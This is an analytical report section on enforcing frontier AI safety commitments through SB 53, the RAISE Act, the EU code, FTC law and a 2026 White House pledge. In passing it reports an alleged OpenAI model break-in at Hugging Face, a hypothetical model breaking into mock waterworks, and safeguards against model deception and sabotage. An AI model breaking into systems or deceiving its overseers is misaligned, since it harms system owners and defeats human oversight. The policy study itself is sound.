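The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has gone further than a pledge but has not set up an inspectorate. In 2023 it agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI through its Hiroshima process. In May 2024 the British government said the Seoul commitments built on this code and other earlier agreements. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, now runs a common form on which companies report how they apply the code, and it publishes their answers.

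The form is voluntary, so it is not an enforcement mechanism. Companies also describe their own practices, which lets a careful writer make weak arrangements sound respectable. Well-designed questions make this harder. If a form for the Seoul commitments asked for the date of the last governance review, a company that had never held one would have to admit it, lie or leave the answer blank.

A common form would also make experiments more useful. The twelve published safety frameworks differ in their headings, terms and level of detail, so comparing them is slow. With standard answers, outsiders could do part of the comparison in an afternoon and see what had changed each year.

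The G7 would be an awkward choice to administer such a form, because it has no Chinese member and three of the signatories are Chinese. But South Korea and Britain, which sponsored the Seoul commitments, could send all twenty companies the same ten questions every year without a treaty, a new law or the power to punish anyone. They could publish the answers on the page that lists the signatories and leave a blank beside the name of any company that did not reply.

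## What has since passed into law and newer pledges

California, New York and the European Union have made parts of paragraphs VI, VII and VIII legally binding, mainly for the largest developers. In September 2026, six signatories made a voluntary pledge at the White House. It is more specific about internal checks than the Seoul commitments.

### The later rules side by side

The RAISE Act is New York's counterpart to California's SB 53. The EU code is the safety chapter of the code of practice that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act.

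| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code | White House pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a very large model | Much the same developers, from January 2027 | Companies that sign and have a model posing "systemic risk" | Six American companies |
| Internal accountability (VI) | Describe governance in the framework, then follow it | Much the same | Assign oversight, ownership, monitoring and assurance, with enough staff, money and computing power | An internal team checks the controls; a board committee oversees |
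| Public transparency (VII) | The framework, changes to it with reasons, and a report on each new model | Much the same | Summaries, where they help to reduce the risk | A roadmap for technical controls |
| Outsiders (VIII) | Disclose how far outsiders took part in assessing a model | Much the same | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Hire an external auditor or evaluator |
| Who checks | State attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | The EU's AI Office | An auditor the company chooses |
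| Cost of a breach | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

### How SB 53 holds a company to its own framework

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. These developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The law defines these roughly as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It therefore sets numerical thresholds for both "frontier" and "severe", which the Seoul text left open.

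The framework has to describe how the company sets thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessments and governs itself. The company, not the state, writes these rules, and the attorney general can seek a fine if the company breaks them.

Suppose the company with the ten mock waterworks is large enough for the law to apply, and its framework promises not to release a model that breaks into at least three of them unless the model's safeguards work. If the model that broke into four lacked working safeguards and the company released it anyway, the attorney general could take the company to court, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments alone.

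SB 53 also adds deadlines to the duties in paragraph VII. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, review its framework at least once a year, and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A model card that came 22 days late, like Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, would normally break the first of these rules. Google could repeat its argument that the release was experimental, because the law exempts access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model, but this would be hard to argue for a model that anyone could use for free.

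The 30-day rule is weaker than it looks, because a company could loosen a threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change four weeks later.

### Why it is unclear what counts as a violation

Stelling and colleagues' warning about vague frameworks applies here. If the waterworks company had promised only to apply "appropriate" safeguards, the attorney general would have to prove that they were inappropriate, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. A company that wants to avoid fines therefore has a reason to make its framework less precise. The law limits this a little, because publishing a framework that omits a required subject is itself a violation, but a company can still cover every subject in vague terms.

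It may also be unclear which of a company's documents is legally binding. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, so a breach of the voluntary policy does not automatically break the law. Anthropic's biological weapons filters were still off for contractors during the law's first three months, but whether that was a violation depends on what Anthropic promised in the compliance framework.

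The statute also has no rule for counting violations. Releasing one model without three promised safeguards could be one violation or three, and perhaps more if the model stays on sale. The count matters because a single $1 million fine is small, at 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company the law covers in full and far less for Google.

### The Midas Project's accusation against OpenAI

The first public dispute came within six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the special safeguards against deception and sabotage. OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance".

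OpenAI interpreted the disputed wording as requiring the extra safeguards only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The two sides also disagreed about whether the model had that ability. OpenAI relied on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, and admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

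OpenAI has the better argument about autonomy, because SB 53 requires a company to follow its framework, not to prove a model harmless, and indirect tests may be the best available. But the law adds little pressure if a company can wait until the day it releases a model to decide what its framework meant.

Tyler Johnston, who founded The Midas Project, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because the law requires companies to do little more than "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. But the accusation remains untested. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

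Private groups cannot seek SB 53's fines, so they have to use other laws. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action against OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law, and cite SB 53 in arguing that the company can't defend itself by saying the model acted on its own.

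### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and closely follows California's SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while SB 53 normally gives 15 days. It also creates an office inside the state's financial regulator to assess the developers and publish a yearly report. This office is close to the monitor that the Seoul commitments lack.

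The EU code is voluntary, but the AI Act imposes the underlying duties on developers whether or not they sign it. Meta declined to sign and still has to show that it meets those duties. The code comes closest to the strong reading of paragraph VI. Under the code, a company has to decide who oversees the risks, who owns them, who monitors them and who provides independent assurance, and give those people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. Larkfield would not meet these requirements, because its chief technology officer fills almost all of these roles herself.

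The code does less for public transparency. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but publish summaries only where these help to assess or reduce the risk. A regulator that can read the full documents and impose fines is probably a better check than a public that reads summaries. But outsiders have to trust the AI Office to act on what it reads.

### The signatories outside all three

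Companies rarely publish how much computing power they used to train a model, so any list of who is covered is partly an estimate. The two American laws almost certainly apply to Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and probably to Amazon and Microsoft. The EU rules cover Mistral. Cohere and IBM signed the EU code, but they may not have a model that its safety chapter covers. That chapter applies only to models that pose systemic risk, normally those trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Nvidia exceeds the revenue threshold in the American laws but may not have trained a large enough model.

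The other nine appear to fall outside all three: 01.AI, G42, Inflection, Magic, MiniMax, Naver, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Z.ai. This could change. The AI Act, for example, would apply to Z.ai or MiniMax if one of their models passed the threshold, because people in Europe use Chinese models. South Korea also has its own AI law, in force since January 2026, with safety duties for models about as large as those California covers.

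Six of those nine have no safety framework for severe risks. The new laws therefore mostly bind companies that had already published one and do little about the signatories that never did. This is partly deliberate, since legislators wanted to spare small developers and reach the companies with the most dangerous models, but it means that the clearest failures to meet the Seoul commitments still carry no penalty.

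The American laws could also disappear. Duball notes that Congress has already tried to override state rules on AI.

### Whether a broken pledge can be a deceptive practice

US consumer law offers another way to enforce a voluntary promise. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive practices, which it defines as statements or omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. This covers promises that the law didn't require. For decades the FTC has brought cases against companies that broke their own privacy policies. It has also brought cases against companies that falsely claimed to belong to a voluntary transatlantic data protection scheme, and these are the best precedent for a case about the Seoul commitments.

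Such a case would still be difficult. The companies made their promises to governments, and few customers have read them, so the FTC would probably have a case only if a company had advertised its compliance. Even then, the vague wording would again help the company. Larkfield could put "we meet the Seoul commitments" on its website and defend the claim by citing the weak reading of paragraph VI.

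Consumer law is also harder to use against the most obvious breaches. A signatory that has published no framework has clearly broken its word, but anyone can see that the framework is missing, so it is hard to say the company misled people about it. The law works better against a hidden breach, such as a company telling customers that it ran every test in its framework when it had skipped one.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice. It can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. For AI companies, an order to keep their published safety promises might matter more than a fine.

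The FTC's inquiries could test this approach. An October report by CBS News (2026), *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, said the agency was investigating possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked both companies for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, according to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It has not said publicly that the Seoul commitments are part of the inquiry. It could bring a case about what the companies told customers without mentioning the commitments, or drop the matter for reasons unrelated to whether pledges are enforceable.

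States have similar laws. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June under its own deceptive practices act, along with claims such as negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation. The state wants up to $10,000 per violation. The Florida Attorney General's Office says in *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that the company marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. A win for Florida would make it more expensive for a company to say one thing about safety in public and another internally, but it would not settle whether breaking a voluntary pledge is deceptive, because the claims are about how OpenAI sold a product.

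### One White House pledge with two names

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a short safety pledge after a lunch at the White House. All six companies had already signed the Seoul commitments.

News reports gave the pledge two titles, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", but these almost certainly refer to the same document. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, quotes the accord's statement that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the same words from the joint commitment. Both articles list the same six signers and the same measures. "Super intelligence"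 is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) note in *AISN #83*. On the day of the accord, he also signed a separate executive order telling federal agencies to use the term.

The pledge asks each company for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and that stop models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
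2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that oversees the work, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no legal duties but leaves open whether governments should eventually turn its measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

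The companies had a large part in writing the accord. *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) cites reports by Semafor and Politico that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea and circulated a draft, and that Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. Leaders from Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed.

### The dates added in December

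The pledge originally had no timetable. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published one. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what each company agreed to do:

| Deadline | What the company should have done |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
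| End of 2026 | Engaged an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Published a plan, with dates, for its technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopted minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Tried to convene independent directors to check its compliance |

Promises with dates are much easier to check, and the Seoul deadline did prompt several companies to publish. But the easiest steps here have the firmest dates. The companies only "aim" to hold the board meeting, and auditors have no deadline for finishing an audit. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and a year later still be discussing what the auditor may examine.

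### What supporters and critics think

Zuckerberg presented the pledge as a start that the whole industry could agree on. Huang told reporters there is no conflict between innovation and safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the pledge a positive step in many ways but noted that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

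The best argument for the pledge is that Congress was not about to pass anything stronger. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had made an earlier set of congressional proposals obsolete and that consensus was hard to reach. Trump continues to oppose federal legislation. The companies agreed to the pledge in one afternoon and had dates for it about nine weeks later.

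Trump's own argument for self-policing is weaker. He told reporters that it was very hard for outsiders to "get into these models" because they are so complex. But outsiders have found a lot when companies gave them access. METR staff already work inside Anthropic, and the British AI Security Institute tests models from several companies.

Critics mainly object that the pledge leaves companies in charge of themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Alex Pascal, who runs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm. He may be too pessimistic about voluntary measures, since OpenAI did hold back training when its tests of Astra gave a worrying result. But Duball cites a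 New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns staff had raised about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face break-in. This supports Pascal's doubts about internal checks, since an internal team is useful only if somebody has to act on its warnings.

### Where it goes further than Seoul

The new pledge is clearly better on internal accountability. A company can satisfy paragraph VI by giving one executive the job, whereas the new pledge's four layers resemble the three lines model with a board committee on top. Larkfield would have to hire an outside auditor and assign some of its directors to read the results, so its chief technology officer could no longer be the only person who knew about a bad test.

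She might still run the internal team that checks the controls, though, since the pledge describes the auditor and the board committee as independent but not that team. "Empower" also does not clearly mean that the team can stop a release. Deutscher notes that the six companies already had several of these measures, so some companies may have little to change.

The pledge also goes further than paragraph VIII by replacing "how, if at all" with a promise to involve an outsider. But the auditor checks only whether the controls are "operating as intended", not whether they are good enough. If the waterworks company intended its safeguards to block only the crudest attacks, an auditor could confirm that they were working as intended.

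The pledge requires less transparency than the Seoul commitments. It doesn't ask companies to publish a framework, their thresholds or the results of an audit. The auditors report to the board committee, and the public learns only what the company chooses to release. The pledge also has no equivalent to the promise in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments to hold back a model whose risks remain too high. A company could complete all four layers, be warned at every layer that a model was dangerous, and release it without breaking the pledge.

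Like the Seoul commitments, the pledge also has no enforcer. The administration's task force negotiated the dates, but the pledge gives it no power to inspect companies or punish those that miss them. Consumer law may work slightly better here than for Seoul, because some of the promises are matters of fact. If a company falsely told customers in January that it had hired an external auditor, the FTC would not need to argue about what "sufficient resources" means.
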